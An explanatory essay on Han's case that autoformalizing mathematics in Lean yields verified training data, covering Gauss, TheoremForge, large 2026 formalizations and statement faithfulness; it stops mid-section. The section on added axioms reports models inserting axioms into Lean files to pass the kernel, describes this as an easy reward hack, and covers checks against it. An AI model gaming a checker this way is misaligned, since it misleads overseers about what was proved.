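# Jesse Michael Han on autoformalization as a source of verified training data

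## Han's claim and the ideas behind it

Jesse Michael Han, a mathematician, founded the AI company Morph Labs and co-founded another, Math, Inc. He believes AI systems should learn to translate mathematics, and in time software and science, into a language in which a computer can check every step. He expects the checked proofs to give later models abundant training material, and the same checking to make the models' answers trustworthy.

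Han came to the idea from formal mathematics. According to AI Engineer's profile *Jesse Han*, he took his doctorate at the University of Pittsburgh under Thomas Hales, who proved Kepler's conjecture on the densest packing of spheres in 1998 and then spent more than a decade getting a computer to verify the proof. With Floris van Doorn, Han wrote a computer-checked proof that the continuum hypothesis is independent of the usual axioms of mathematics. The hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and independence means that the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. At OpenAI, Han worked on theorem proving with language models and helped develop proof artifact co-training, a method that extracts extra training examples from the internal structure of existing formal proofs. It raised the model's success rate on theorems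 from about 32% to 48%. The method was a small, early example of what he now proposes on a large scale. At Morph, he released a chat assistant for formal proofs in 2023, warning that it invented lemmas, and later moved the company into cloud infrastructure for AI agents. He is now chief executive of Math, Inc., whose agent Gauss turns published mathematics into checked proofs.

### Lean and what it checks

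The language in question is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements together with their proofs. Take the fact that there is no largest natural number: for every natural number n there is a natural number m greater than n. In Lean it can look like this:

```
theorem exists_larger (n : Nat) : ∃ m, n < m :=
  ⟨n + 1, Nat.lt_add_one n⟩
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement, and everything after it is the proof. The proof is a pair consisting of a suitable number, n + 1, and a fact from Lean's library, that n is less than n + 1. A small core program, the kernel, checks that the pair has exactly the form the statement requires. If the author had offered n itself as the larger number, the kernel would have rejected the proof, no matter who wrote it or how persuasive the accompanying comments were. The statement is a type, like "integer" or "text" in other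 programming languages, and the proof is a program of that type. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matters later in the argument about software.

Most proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, its main community library of mathematics. According to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a set of slides from 2026, Mathlib has more than 270,000 theorems and 2.2 million lines, from over 750 contributors.

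Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical prose into such a language. Wu's definition in *Autoformalization with large language models* covers both proofs and specifications, which are formal statements of what a program or solution must do. The kernel can check the resulting proof, but it has no access to what the prose meant. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (2026), warn mathematicians that a Lean certificate establishes only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. In the example above, suppose the translator had written "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Then m = n would satisfy the statement, and the kernel would accept the proof, but the theorem would no longer establish that the numbers go on forever. The formal statement would lack faithfulness, which means having the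 same meaning as the informal original.

### The problem of known answers

Reasoning models, the language models that write out a long chain of thought before answering, get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This automatic mark is called a verifiable reward. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* explains that in at least one prominent case, the Chinese model R1, the reward depended only on the final answer, not the steps leading to it. The method suits tasks that a machine can mark, so *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger at checkable tasks than at others.

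Morph built its case on this limitation. In a 2025 post, *Verified Superintelligence*, the company argued that reasoning models had reached a limit because they can improve only where someone already has the answer, such as a known solution to a mathematics problem or tests for a coding exercise. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a model that has practised on solved problems can get better at unsolved ones. But practice material may run short, especially at a level of difficulty the model can still learn from.

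A proof checker loosens the constraint because its kernel needs no answer key. It can check a proof of an open conjecture in the same way as a proof of a textbook exercise. It also checks every step, so a model cannot earn the reward by reaching a true conclusion through bad reasoning. But it needs a formal statement to check the proof against, and nearly all of the enormous number of interesting statements mathematicians have written are in prose. This is why translation is so important in Han's programme.

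### The argument in five premises

The argument below is pieced together from Han's remarks, his companies' texts and the earlier work of his colleague Christian Szegedy.

1. AI can translate informal mathematics into Lean at scale.
2. Each proof that the kernel accepts can serve as training data and as a reward.
3. The supply of such proofs grows as models improve, because better models translate and prove more.
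4. The check makes the models' outputs reliable as well as making the models more capable.
5. Most of science and software can take the same form.

If all five hold, mathematics is the place to start building what Han calls verified superintelligence, a future reasoning model whose outputs an algorithm can check.

The premise about translation is the oldest, and Szegedy put it forward before Han did. Szegedy, a computer scientist known for his work on image recognition, has studied automated reasoning with neural networks since 2016, according to TWIML AI's profile *Christian Szegedy*. His 2020 paper, *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a system that would learn to translate natural-language mathematics into machine-checkable form, ideally by bootstrapping from raw text with little human help. He argued that building one was a promising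 route to general-purpose reasoning across mathematics and computer science. The paper already contained much of the later programme, including the idea that a translator and a reasoner would improve together. Szegedy joined Morph as chief scientist in 2025.

The premise was speculative at the time and remained so for several years. In *Formalize everything, now!*, Asher (2026) recalls that in late 2024 a new grant of some £934,000 was to fund five years of work by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Buzzard planned only to trace the proof back to results already known in the 1980s. An AI system formalized the theorem in September 2026. A month later, in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reported that he and his collaborators had formalized a major theorem on the equations of fluid flow in roughly 48 hours, and one of his own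 papers, 145 pages long, in about 36 hours. Liehr and his co-authors now offer a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that relies on no results outside itself and Mathlib. For research mathematics, the premise no longer needs much defence, provided someone reads the statements.

Han has mostly presented this part of the work to mathematicians as a practical tool. In September 2025 he and his colleague Jared Duker Lichtman spoke about Gauss at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, and two days later at MIT. The abstracts, in the programme of Harvard CMSA (2025) and in Lichtman and Han's *Gauss* (2025), describe Gauss as an aid to working mathematicians, especially those who do not write formal code. Neither abstract mentions training future models.

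In *A new dawn*, an unsigned and undated vision page that was on its website by December 2025, Math, Inc. writes that verified proofs "double as clear reward signals for reinforcement learning", and that mathematics therefore becomes a training environment. This covers only half of the premise that each checked proof serves twice. A proof serves as a reward when the kernel accepts it and training reinforces whatever produced it. It also serves as data, because it stays in the collection and later models can be trained on it. Han's own research at OpenAI concerned this second use.

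### A library that grows with its authors

The same vision page contains the fullest statement of the claim that the supply will keep growing. Math, Inc. estimates that Mathlib now holds the equivalent of fifty textbooks and expects a library a hundred times larger, not counting software and the products of modern science. The company pictures the library as a network in which a result's importance depends on how many others connect to it. Its example is the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. Hundreds of other theorems depend on it, so proving it would establish them all.

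In this account, the library grows through expansion, which adds new results, and compression, which reorganises existing material under more general definitions, as Alexander Grothendieck did for algebraic geometry in the 1960s. The company plans to train agents to seek mathematics "with high network value" and describes the outcome as a "virtuous cycle" in which more capable agents enlarge and tidy the library, which in turn produces more capable agents.

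The argument depends on the network measure more than it may seem, because correct proofs alone are trivially easy to multiply. A short program could generate endless true statements about sums of whole numbers, and the kernel would accept every one, but no model would learn much from them. The argument requires an ample supply of proofs that teach something, and the kernel cannot distinguish those from the rest. Math, Inc. proposes connectivity as a substitute for a mathematician's sense of what is interesting. It might work, though an agent rewarded for connections could presumably also learn to produce clusters of lemmas that cite one another to no purpose.

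The strongest wording under Han's own name is in *Autoformalization is Required for Sovereignty* (2026), an essay in which the investment firm Robot explains why it is putting more money into Math, Inc. Tarun Chitra, Han and Lichtman are listed as co-authors. The essay describes a cycle in which each formalization extends the library, the larger library provides richer training signals, these produce more capable agents, and the agents formalize harder results. It says that "the loop compounds," but neither the essay nor the vision page calls the supply of verified training data unlimited. As evidence, the essay cites the growing size of Gauss's projects, but the projects could also have grown because the underlying language models improved for other reasons. Showing that the loop itself compounds would require training a model on the new proofs and comparing it with an otherwise identical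 model trained without them. The essay reports no such comparison.

Turning proofs into a library is a further difficulty. In Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), the company concedes that a proof which compiles "is not the end of the story", and that organising and maintaining formal knowledge is harder than producing it. The project's code reached 500,000 lines before Gauss cut it to about 200,000. Armstrong and his collaborators produced three formalizations in two or three weeks. These come to roughly 890,000 lines, about two fifths of the size of Mathlib, but that does not mean they formalized two fifths as much mathematics. Line counts show that the raw supply is now large, but they are a poor measure of how much a model could learn from it.

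### Reliability and reach

Of the ideas behind the claim, Han himself has argued most directly for the idea that checking will make AI reliable. In *The infrastructure for the singularity*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in June 2025, he traced the alignment problem to the shortcomings of natural language and called for a computational language offering "algorithmic guarantees of the correctness of outputs". He said verified superintelligence would use formal verification software "to reflect upon and improve its own reasoning" and would express its results in a form that an algorithm can check. The remark about improvement also bears on the argument about capability. However, he did not mention Lean or autoformalization, or describe proofs as training data.

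In his demonstrations, Han also used the word "verifier" in a looser sense than the theory requires. In one, several agents raced to start a web server, and the test was whether the server ran. In another, an agent playing chess consulted a restricted chess engine that evaluated positions. An engine's evaluation is a useful estimate of who stands better, but it is not a proof. The server test and the engine can both supply a reward for reinforcement learning, but only a proof checker supplies the kind of guarantee Han was describing.

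The companies have gone further than he did on stage. Morph's post promised "trustless alignment", meaning that users would not need to trust how a model was trained because they could validate each output themselves. Szegedy made a similar argument in an interview that September. As summarised in TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), the conversation contrasted the informal reasoning of current language models, which is open to error and subversion, with the provably correct reasoning that formal systems allow. On its vision page, Math, Inc. promises to eliminate untrustworthy output "entirely" by requiring every solution to pass both verification and validation. The kernel can check the first, which the company defines as adherence to a formal specification, but not the second, which is conformity to the informal demands of the task.

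The final premise, that most of science and software can take this form, is the broadest and has the least support. The vision page's slogan for it is "Solve math, solve everything". The company lists program behaviour, chip verification, game strategy, protein folding and the development of AI algorithms as suitable problems, and its stated condition is that a problem be "specifiable unambiguously and verifiable through pure logic". The essay on sovereignty does include an argument for software, based on the Curry–Howard correspondence. On this argument, since proofs are programs, the ability to check a proof and the ability to check a piece of software are "the same skill".

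This is roughly right for the checker, since one kernel can handle both. But a model that has become good at proving theorems may not be equally good at proving that an operating system never crashes, and the essay itself names specification as the real bottleneck for software. Somebody has to write down what the operating system is supposed to do. Protein folding fits the stated condition even less well. A proof can establish what follows from a mathematical model of a protein, but whether the molecule behaves as the model predicts has to be tested in the laboratory. Szegedy's 2020 version was more modest in this respect, as he claimed general reasoning for mathematics and computer science, where a formal statement can capture the whole problem.

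## How autoformalization produces training data, and how much it has produced

Han's argument depends on a process in which a system translates an informal statement into Lean and searches for a proof, submitting each attempt to Lean's kernel for checking. The developers collect the proofs that pass and train the system's model on them. The improved model then attempts harder statements.

Take the schoolbook fact that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The translator writes everything before the sign `:=`, and the proof search has to supply the rest:

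```
theorem odd_add_odd (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n + 1, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines of the proof write a as 2m + 1 and b as 2n + 1. The last line has to give a number whose double is a + b. A model might first try m + n, and Lean would report an error, because 2(m + n) is two less than a + b. Given the error message, the model might then try m + n + 1, which works. This exercise yields three training examples: the prose with its formal statement, the formal statement with its proof, and the failed attempt with its error message and repair.

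The last step in the loop is to retrain the model on these proofs. Without retraining, the process still produces proofs that mathematicians may want for their own sake, but it doesn't improve any model. The companies behind the largest projects of 2025 and 2026 have published their proofs but said little about retraining.

### Two early experiments

Han studied retraining years before his companies built a translator. In *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (2021), Han, Jason Rute and colleagues described proof artifact co-training, which they used because people had written too few Lean proofs to train a language model well. A person writes a Lean proof as a short series of commands, and Lean expands these into a much more detailed object that spells out every step. The method turns this object into exercises, such as filling in a hidden piece or predicting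 the next lemma. The model practised on these exercises alongside its main task of choosing the next command, and its success rate rose by 16 points without any new mathematics. However, the method can only rework proofs that already exist.

Expert iteration removes that limit, since the model finds the proofs itself. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), Stanislas Polu, Han and colleagues gave a model formal statements without proofs. The model searched for proofs, the researchers added the ones Lean accepted to its training data, and the retrained model searched again. On a set of artificial inequalities graded by difficulty, the model proved harder ones over successive rounds. On miniF2F, a benchmark of formalized competition problems, the method scored 41.2%, compared with the previous best of 29.3%.

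In the paper's most important comparison, alternating search with training solved far more problems than search alone, using the same amount of computation. This is direct evidence that the loop works for theorem proving, at least on a small scale. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof later took reinforcement learning in Lean to olympiad level. However, Polu, Han and their colleagues relied on competition-style statements that people had put into Lean by hand. Autoformalization is supposed to supply such problems, which the model could not produce itself.

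### What a checked example costs

Few developers publish the price of their data, but Tao and Xu (2026) did in *TheoremForge*, after running an open pipeline on 2,000 problems. Two models trained for formal mathematics did the basic translating and proving. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, tidied the wording of each problem, looked up relevant library facts, repaired failed proofs and split hard theorems into smaller goals. A panel of other language models then voted on whether the formal statement matched the original.

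Lean accepted a formal statement for 81.3% of the problems and a proof for 14.45%, or 289 problems. The panel approved 252 of those proofs, or 12.6% of the problems. The other 37 are awkward training data because they are good examples of proving, but their formal statements are bad translations of the problems.

The 252 successes cost an average of $0.481 each, or about $121 for the whole run. That figure appears to leave out the specialist models, which the pipeline called 24,056 times, or about 95 times per success. Tao and Xu drew their problems from two collections that together contain about 224,000 problems. If the remaining problems went equally well, the pipeline would turn both collections into some 28,000 verified examples for less than $14,000, plus the cost of running the specialist models. A large laboratory could easily afford that and would run out of problems before it ran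 out of money.

It would also run short of difficult problems. Only 11 of the verified problems counted as hard, while the success rate on the easy problems from one collection was 47.3%. A pipeline like this therefore tends to produce data about things that models can already do, which is the data they need least. The experiments date from December 2025, and today's models would surely solve more problems, but any model will have this bias.

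Tao and Xu extracted more training data from the run by keeping the useful parts of failed attempts, much as Han's co-training extracted more from finished proofs. When the pipeline failed to prove a theorem, some of the theorem's smaller goals often had valid proofs. Failed runs supplied 1,129 proofs this way, compared with 693 from successful runs. However, Tao and Xu did not carry out the last step of the loop, and they acknowledge that they have not fully measured how the data affects a model trained on it.

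### Gauss

Math, Inc.'s Gauss works on whole theories. In September 2025 the company announced that Gauss had formalized the strong Prime Number Theorem in three weeks. The ordinary theorem gives roughly x/log x as the number of primes up to x. The strong form gives a more precise estimate, with an error at most of the order of x·exp(−c√(log x)) for some positive constant c. The formalization contains about 25,000 lines of Lean, with over 1,000 theorems and definitions. An earlier formalization, by Morph's system Trinity, was 3,500 lines long.

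The company contrasted the three weeks with the 18 months that a human project led by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao had spent on related results. Rute, Han's former co-author, pointed out that many participants had been learning Lean as they went, and that experts would have been much faster.

In a public thread, Rute and many other Lean users asked the company's Auguste Poiroux how much of the work Gauss had done. Poiroux (2025) said in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion* that Gauss had generated four of the files, and that the team had adapted three others from the human project, with Gauss repairing the proofs. People had written the blueprint, the plan that divides the proof into small lemmas, although a language model had supplied some of its informal proofs. When Gauss got stuck, it returned an analysis of what had gone wrong. The cause could be a mistranslated statement, a step that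 was too large, or an error in the blueprint. A mathematician then corrected the text or added intermediate steps.

The blueprint gave Gauss a good deal of help. Several users noticed that its lemmas were so elementary that an ordinary proof would have left most of them unstated. Poiroux agreed that the blueprint was dense, but replied that Gauss had improved during the project and could bridge larger gaps as it approached the final theorem. Gauss might have improved without any retraining, because it had more finished lemmas to draw on. That would still modestly support the claim that a growing library makes the next proof easier.

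Other users looked at the code. David Renshaw ran a tool that checks whether a single existing fact could finish a proof. He found one lemma that duplicated another and two that followed trivially from facts already available. Filippo Nuccio searched for the Lean keywords that introduce new mathematical structures and found none. Rute counted about 30 definitions, all basic. He expected a project that needed many new concepts, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, to be "a very different beast".

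Rute also wrote that "it is not even clear if they are training a model", since Gauss could be a large system of agents built around existing models. This question matters most for Han's argument, but Poiroux does not appear to have answered it. He had already answered a narrower question from Kevin Buzzard, saying that the team had not trained Gauss on the human Prime Number Theorem project. Math, Inc. also did not disclose the cost when another user asked, and someone who attended Han and Lichtman's talk at MIT that week found it "very light on technical details". The project is therefore evidence that AI could translate a substantial body of mathematics with expert help, but it provides no evidence that the translations improved a model.

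The American defence research agency DARPA supports Math, Inc. through its Exponentiating Mathematics programme, but the official who runs the programme expressed the same reservation about human help. In slides hosted by the Topos Institute (2026), the official praised the "amazing progress" of 2025 but added that people had still checked and corrected the translations and elaborated the proof by hand.

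Gauss's next big project, on sphere packing, partly met the objection. The sphere packing problem is to find how densely identical spheres can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska solved it for eight dimensions in 2016, and soon afterwards she and four colleagues solved it for 24. In March 2024, she and Sidharth Hariharan launched a project to formalize the eight-dimensional proof, and their team wrote a blueprint and about 70,000 lines of code. According to Math, Inc., Gauss proved everything that remained in five days in February 2026, work the team had expected to take another six months. The team's own paper, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), also credits Gauss with the final stages.

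The 24-dimensional case took two more weeks and had no blueprint. "We only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else," Poiroux told Scientific American, and Gauss turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. Gauss had a head start because the two proofs use similar techniques and the eight-dimensional one was already in Lean. Poiroux also said that in many areas of mathematics the building blocks were still missing and Gauss could not yet formalize the proofs.

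Gauss pruned the code before release, but apparently not enough. The human team carried on with its own version and tried to clean up the AI's code, but decided it was easier to throw that code away and start again, still with a lot of help from AI. Seven experienced Lean users give this account in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They write that, apart from demonstrating the technology, the episode "contributed nothing to mathematics", and they accuse Math, Inc. of trying to hijack the project. Poiroux has conceded that in the excitement the company "didn't fully consider the consequences".

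Code that mathematicians discard might still be useful for training, because the kernel accepts it. But Han and his colleagues also expect the library to make each new formalization easier, which requires code that people can build on.

### The twelve-month aim

When Math, Inc. announced the Prime Number Theorem result, it said it aimed to increase the amount of formal code in the world by a factor of 100 to 1,000 within 12 months. Mathlib alone had about two million lines, so even a factor of 100 meant at least 200 million lines by September 2026.

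The largest contribution by that date came from Anthropic. Over 11 days, dozens of agents running an internal Claude model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof is 13 million lines long. The agents proved 30,300 theorems along the way and used 29,500 of them. Anthropic says the work took about six billion output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or roughly 200,000 per theorem. The agents followed a published version of the proof, and the human in charge gave no mathematical advice beyond occasional remarks about which result to tackle next, far less than the line-by-line help Gauss had needed a year earlier.

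Checking a proof this large takes a powerful computer. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, and he recounts in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own machine ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A training run avoids this problem if it checks one small lemma at a time.

Even larger projects followed shortly after the deadline. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean, or nearly the length of Mathlib every day. The agents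 started from a blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have put online in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The agents had to depart from the published arguments in 34 noteworthy places, so the formalization contains some mathematics that was not in the sources.

Nine days later, Axiom released a Lean translation of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, which it presents as a library for others to reuse (*The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*). *AutoformBot* (2026) describes a similar but smaller project that Meta had done earlier with 26 open-access textbooks. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which has more than 17 million lines according to *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026).

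| Formalization | Date | Lines of Lean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Prime Number Theorem (Math, Inc.) | September 2025 | 25,000 | Math, Inc. |
| Sphere packing (Math, Inc. and human team) | February 2026 | 200,000 | Math, Inc. |
| 26 textbooks (Meta) | May 2026 | 500,000 | *AutoformBot* |
| Ten research results (OpenAI) | August 2026 | 550,000 | Asher |
| Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture (OpenAI) | by September 2026 | 1.2 million | Asher |
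| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | by September 2026 | 13 million | Anthropic |
| Finite simple groups (Axiom) | October 2026 | 43.1 million | Axiom |
| Stacks Project (Axiom) | November 2026 | 16 million | Axiom |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge) | November 2026 | over 17 million | *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* |

The projects up to September 2026 total about 15 million lines, less than a tenth of the 200 million minimum, and Math, Inc. produced only a tiny share of them. By late November the total was about 92 million, or roughly 95 million with Mathlib, which is still less than half the minimum. That total leaves out smaller projects, the Lean code in OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, and private company code. The target date was too optimistic, and so was the expectation, at least for public code, that Math, Inc. would do the work. But at the pace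 of October and November, public code would pass 200 million lines within months.

Not all of the lines contain new material. The unit distance disproof is a short argument, and its formalization took about 33,000 lines with two background results assumed. Proving those results as well brought the total to 1.2 million. Asher complains that the Fermat, unit distance and sphere packing projects each rebuilt such prerequisites separately, in incompatible forms. Training a model on all three would presumably repeat a lot of the same mathematics.

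### Data first or capability first

Han argues that formal data makes models more capable. The two early experiments support this for theorem proving, and TheoremForge provides some more recent evidence. Its specialist prover, trained on formal data, completed 69.9% of the successful proofs by itself. The general-purpose model accounted for the rest, by splitting theorems into smaller goals or repairing errors. In a smaller test on 100 problems, Tao and Xu kept the specialists but swapped the general-purpose model, and the share of verified problems ranged from 13% to 33%. The specialists alone verified 15%. Training on formal data provided a base, and most of the improvement beyond it depended on the general-purpose model's capability.

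In the large projects of 2026, capability seems to have come first. Anthropic describes the model that wrote the Fermat proof as a general-purpose research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. That model existed before the 13 million lines did, when all the public Lean code in the world probably amounted to several million lines. Its training may well have included private formal data or rewards from Lean, which Anthropic does not discuss. But the large body of public formal code that these models wrote cannot explain the abilities they used to write it.

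Better organisation mattered too. The first attempts at Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which and lets agents search for results to reuse. Anthropic also finds that Claude often writes partial Lean proofs while working on new problems, apparently to test its ideas. The checker can therefore help the model while it works, without any training on the output.

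The roughly 90 million new lines could still improve the next generation of models, as Han expects. Morph seemed likely to test this, since it had promised a model of its own, MAGI-1, as a step towards verified superintelligence. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have released one.

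## What a checked proof guarantees about reliability

Han's companies expect the kernel to make AI models both trustworthy and more capable. The kernel certifies only that a given proof establishes a given formal statement from the accepted axioms. Within those limits the guarantee is very strong, and it does not weaken as models improve. A more capable model can write a more persuasive false argument in English, but it cannot get a false step past a kernel that works correctly. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* points out that users can also export a Lean proof and check it independently, so they don't have to rely on a single program.

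### Added axioms and altered statements

Most proofs in Lean use at most three standard axioms, which nearly all mathematicians accept. But a Lean file can declare other axioms, including the theorem it is supposed to prove, and the kernel will accept the resulting one-line "proof". In the online thread where Poiroux answered questions about Gauss, another user recalled Szegedy saying on a podcast that GPT-5 tended to insert axioms into Lean code. For a model in reinforcement learning, adding an axiom may be the easiest way to earn the reward, so developers have to rule out extra axioms before they use the kernel to grade proofs.

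Earlier code in a file can also change what a theorem means by altering how Lean interprets its statement. Jason Rute mentioned a tool, SafeVerify, that checks for both tricks.

Math, Inc. built similar checks into *FormalQualBench*, a benchmark of theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams. Each problem is a small Lean file containing the necessary definitions and one main theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. The agent writes its proof in a separate file, and a program called Comparator checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof uses only the three standard axioms. The benchmark is a good test of whether an agent can prove a theorem without cheating, but it doesn't test how faithfully the agent translates mathematics into Lean, because the formal statements are already supplied.

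### One half in Lean

Rute gave the Gauss team a tiny example of an unfaithful translation. Suppose a proof needs the fact that one half is less than one, and the translator writes the first of these two lines:

```
theorem half_less_than_one : 1/2 < 1 := by norm_num
theorem half_less_than_one' : (1/2 : ℚ) < 1 := by norm_num
```

By default, Lean treats these numerals as natural numbers, and division of natural numbers rounds down. In the first line, 1/2 is therefore 0, and the theorem states that 0 is less than 1. The kernel rightly accepts the theorem, but it isn't the intended fact about fractions. The second line specifies rational numbers (ℚ) and states what the proof needs. The same command for routine arithmetic, `norm_num`, proves both lines, so the mistake can't be detected from the proof.

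Poiroux replied that such errors had happened a few times during the work on the Prime Number Theorem. In later steps, Gauss sometimes skipped the bad lemmas and sometimes used them. The team checked the critical statements by hand.

The same slip soon occurred in the human-led project on the Prime Number Theorem. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality containing n^(3/2), which GitHub Copilot had helped to translate. The translation used natural-number division, so 3/2 became 1. AlphaProof quickly proved the wrong inequality. Tao took the blame, saying he had not reviewed the statement carefully enough because it "looked" right.

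Tao considered this a minor setback because anyone who tried to use the lemma would have discovered the error. A project's final theorem has no later steps that would expose such an error, so he made his reassurance conditional on the final statements being right.

Some mistranslations even produce theorems that apply to nothing. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a lecture from 2026, gives the example of translating "every prime greater than 2 is odd" as a theorem about primes equal to 4. No such primes exist, so the theorem is vacuously true and the kernel accepts it.

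The harm these errors do in training depends on what the model is supposed to learn. A model learning to translate would pick up the mistake in Rute's first line, but one learning to prove would not be harmed, because 0 is less than 1 and `norm_num` proves it.

Developers have relied on this difference. In *Autoformalization of Coding Problems*, GasStationManager (2024) recalled David Silver of Google DeepMind saying that the translations used to train AlphaProof did not have to be correct. Rute replied that DeepSeek-Prover had also learned from correct and incorrect translations. Rute added that Wu's *Autoformalization with large language models* had shown that a prover could be trained on mostly wrong translations.

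This supports Han's claim about capability but counts against the idea that reliability comes with it. The loop can keep improving the prover using unfaithful statements without making the translations any more trustworthy.

### Trinity and the abc theorem

People can establish faithfulness where it matters, as they did for Trinity, the system Morph announced in June 2025. Trinity's work was related to the abc conjecture, which concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The conjecture uses rad(n), the product of the distinct primes that divide n. For 1 + 8 = 9, abc is 72 and rad(72) is 2 × 3 = 6, which is unusually small compared with c. The conjecture is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples have rad(abc) < c^(1−ε).

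Trinity formalized a much weaker classical theorem by de Bruijn. For small ε, the number of exceptional triples with entries up to N is at most a constant times N^(2/3). There are on the order of N² triples in total, so the share of exceptions approaches zero as N grows, and the conjecture is true "almost always".

Morph Labs' *The abc conjecture almost always* calls the formalization "completely machine-generated", but also says that people supplied the blueprint. The blueprint divided the proof into 67 lemmas. As Kevin Buzzard understood it, Lichtman had written the statements and listed which earlier ones each depended on, without giving proofs. According to Eric Wieser, the team extended the blueprint when Trinity could not prove a lemma, though apparently not often. Srinivas (2025), in *Autoformalization of the probabilistic abc-conjecture*, compared this kind of editing to a Ouija board,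 because if people keep adjusting the plan until the system succeeds, it is hard to tell whether they or the system are guiding the proof.

That doubt concerns how much credit Trinity deserves, not whether the theorem is the right one. Before any AI was involved, Bhavik Mehta, who presented the result, and a colleague had written their own Lean definitions for the problem. Mehta proved in Lean that Trinity's version of rad agrees with Mathlib's for every positive number, and that Trinity's set of exceptional triples is the same as theirs. He then stated de Bruijn's theorem in his own terms and derived it from Trinity's proof. Anyone satisfied with Mehta's definitions therefore doesn't need to read Trinity's definitions or its thousands of lines of proof.

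The check was worth making because the theorem leaves room for exactly the kind of mistake Rute described. Trinity wrote the exponent, 2/3, as a division of real numbers. As a division of natural numbers, 2/3 would be 0, and N⁰ is 1, so the theorem would have bounded the number of exceptions by a fixed constant, which is the abc conjecture itself. This mistake would probably have been noticed, because Trinity would have had to prove something far harder. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous because they can go unnoticed.

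Mehta's method is about as convincing as a test of faithfulness can be, but it needs a trusted human version to compare with, and most of the enormous library that Math, Inc. imagines will have none. Patrick Shafto, who runs the DARPA programme that supports the company, lists "Is the formalization the same?" first among four challenges. In *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, he suggests deriving consequences from a formal theorem and comparing them with those mathematicians have stated informally. He adds that minor results deep inside a proof may have no informal counterpart.

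### Measuring faithfulness

*StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) automates Mehta's kind of comparison for problems that already have a human translation. It counts a machine translation as correct if Lean can derive each translation from the other. It allows only a simple automatic search and requires each derivation to use the statement it starts from, because otherwise a strong prover could "derive" any true theorem from any other by proving it from scratch.

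Their best model matched the human statement on its first attempt for 40.5% of the problems in one benchmark and 26.7% in another, the highest scores at the time. The test is strict and rejects some good translations, so the true figures were higher. Poiroux had also worked on this problem before Gauss. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, by Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, introduces an improved measure that correlates strongly with human judgement, along with 3,752 annotated examples for testing such measures.

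Published accuracy can also be much too high.

Faulty statements also appear in benchmarks for AI provers. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning with Formal/Informal Statements* (2025) argues that benchmark creators should verify that their work is complete and free of errors. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an automated scan of about 10,000 problems from the five most widely used Lean test sets. The tools flagged thousands as suspicious and mechanically confirmed that nearly 400, or about 4%, were broken. Some omitted a necessary condition, while others didn't account for Lean's arithmetic, in which 3 − 5 is 0 for natural numbers and dividing by zero gives 0. Correcting the problems raised some models' scores and lowered others.

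Occasionally the fault is in the original paper. *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (UW PLSE, 2026) describes how a University of Washington researcher asked an agent to formalize a paper about rounding numbers twice. The agent kept adding assumptions that were not in the paper. When asked to do without them, it tried, gave up, and eventually produced a counterexample. The researcher found that the paper's definition of one rounding method was incomplete and that the agent had filled the gap wrongly. Formalization exposed this ambiguity, which only the author could resolve.

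### Alignment as a problem of language

That episode slightly supports Han's view of AI safety. In his 2025 talk *Infrastructure for the Singularity*, he invoked Wittgenstein and traced all alignment problems to "the insufficiencies of our language". He said developers had struck a "Faustian bargain" with natural language to unlock their models' capabilities.

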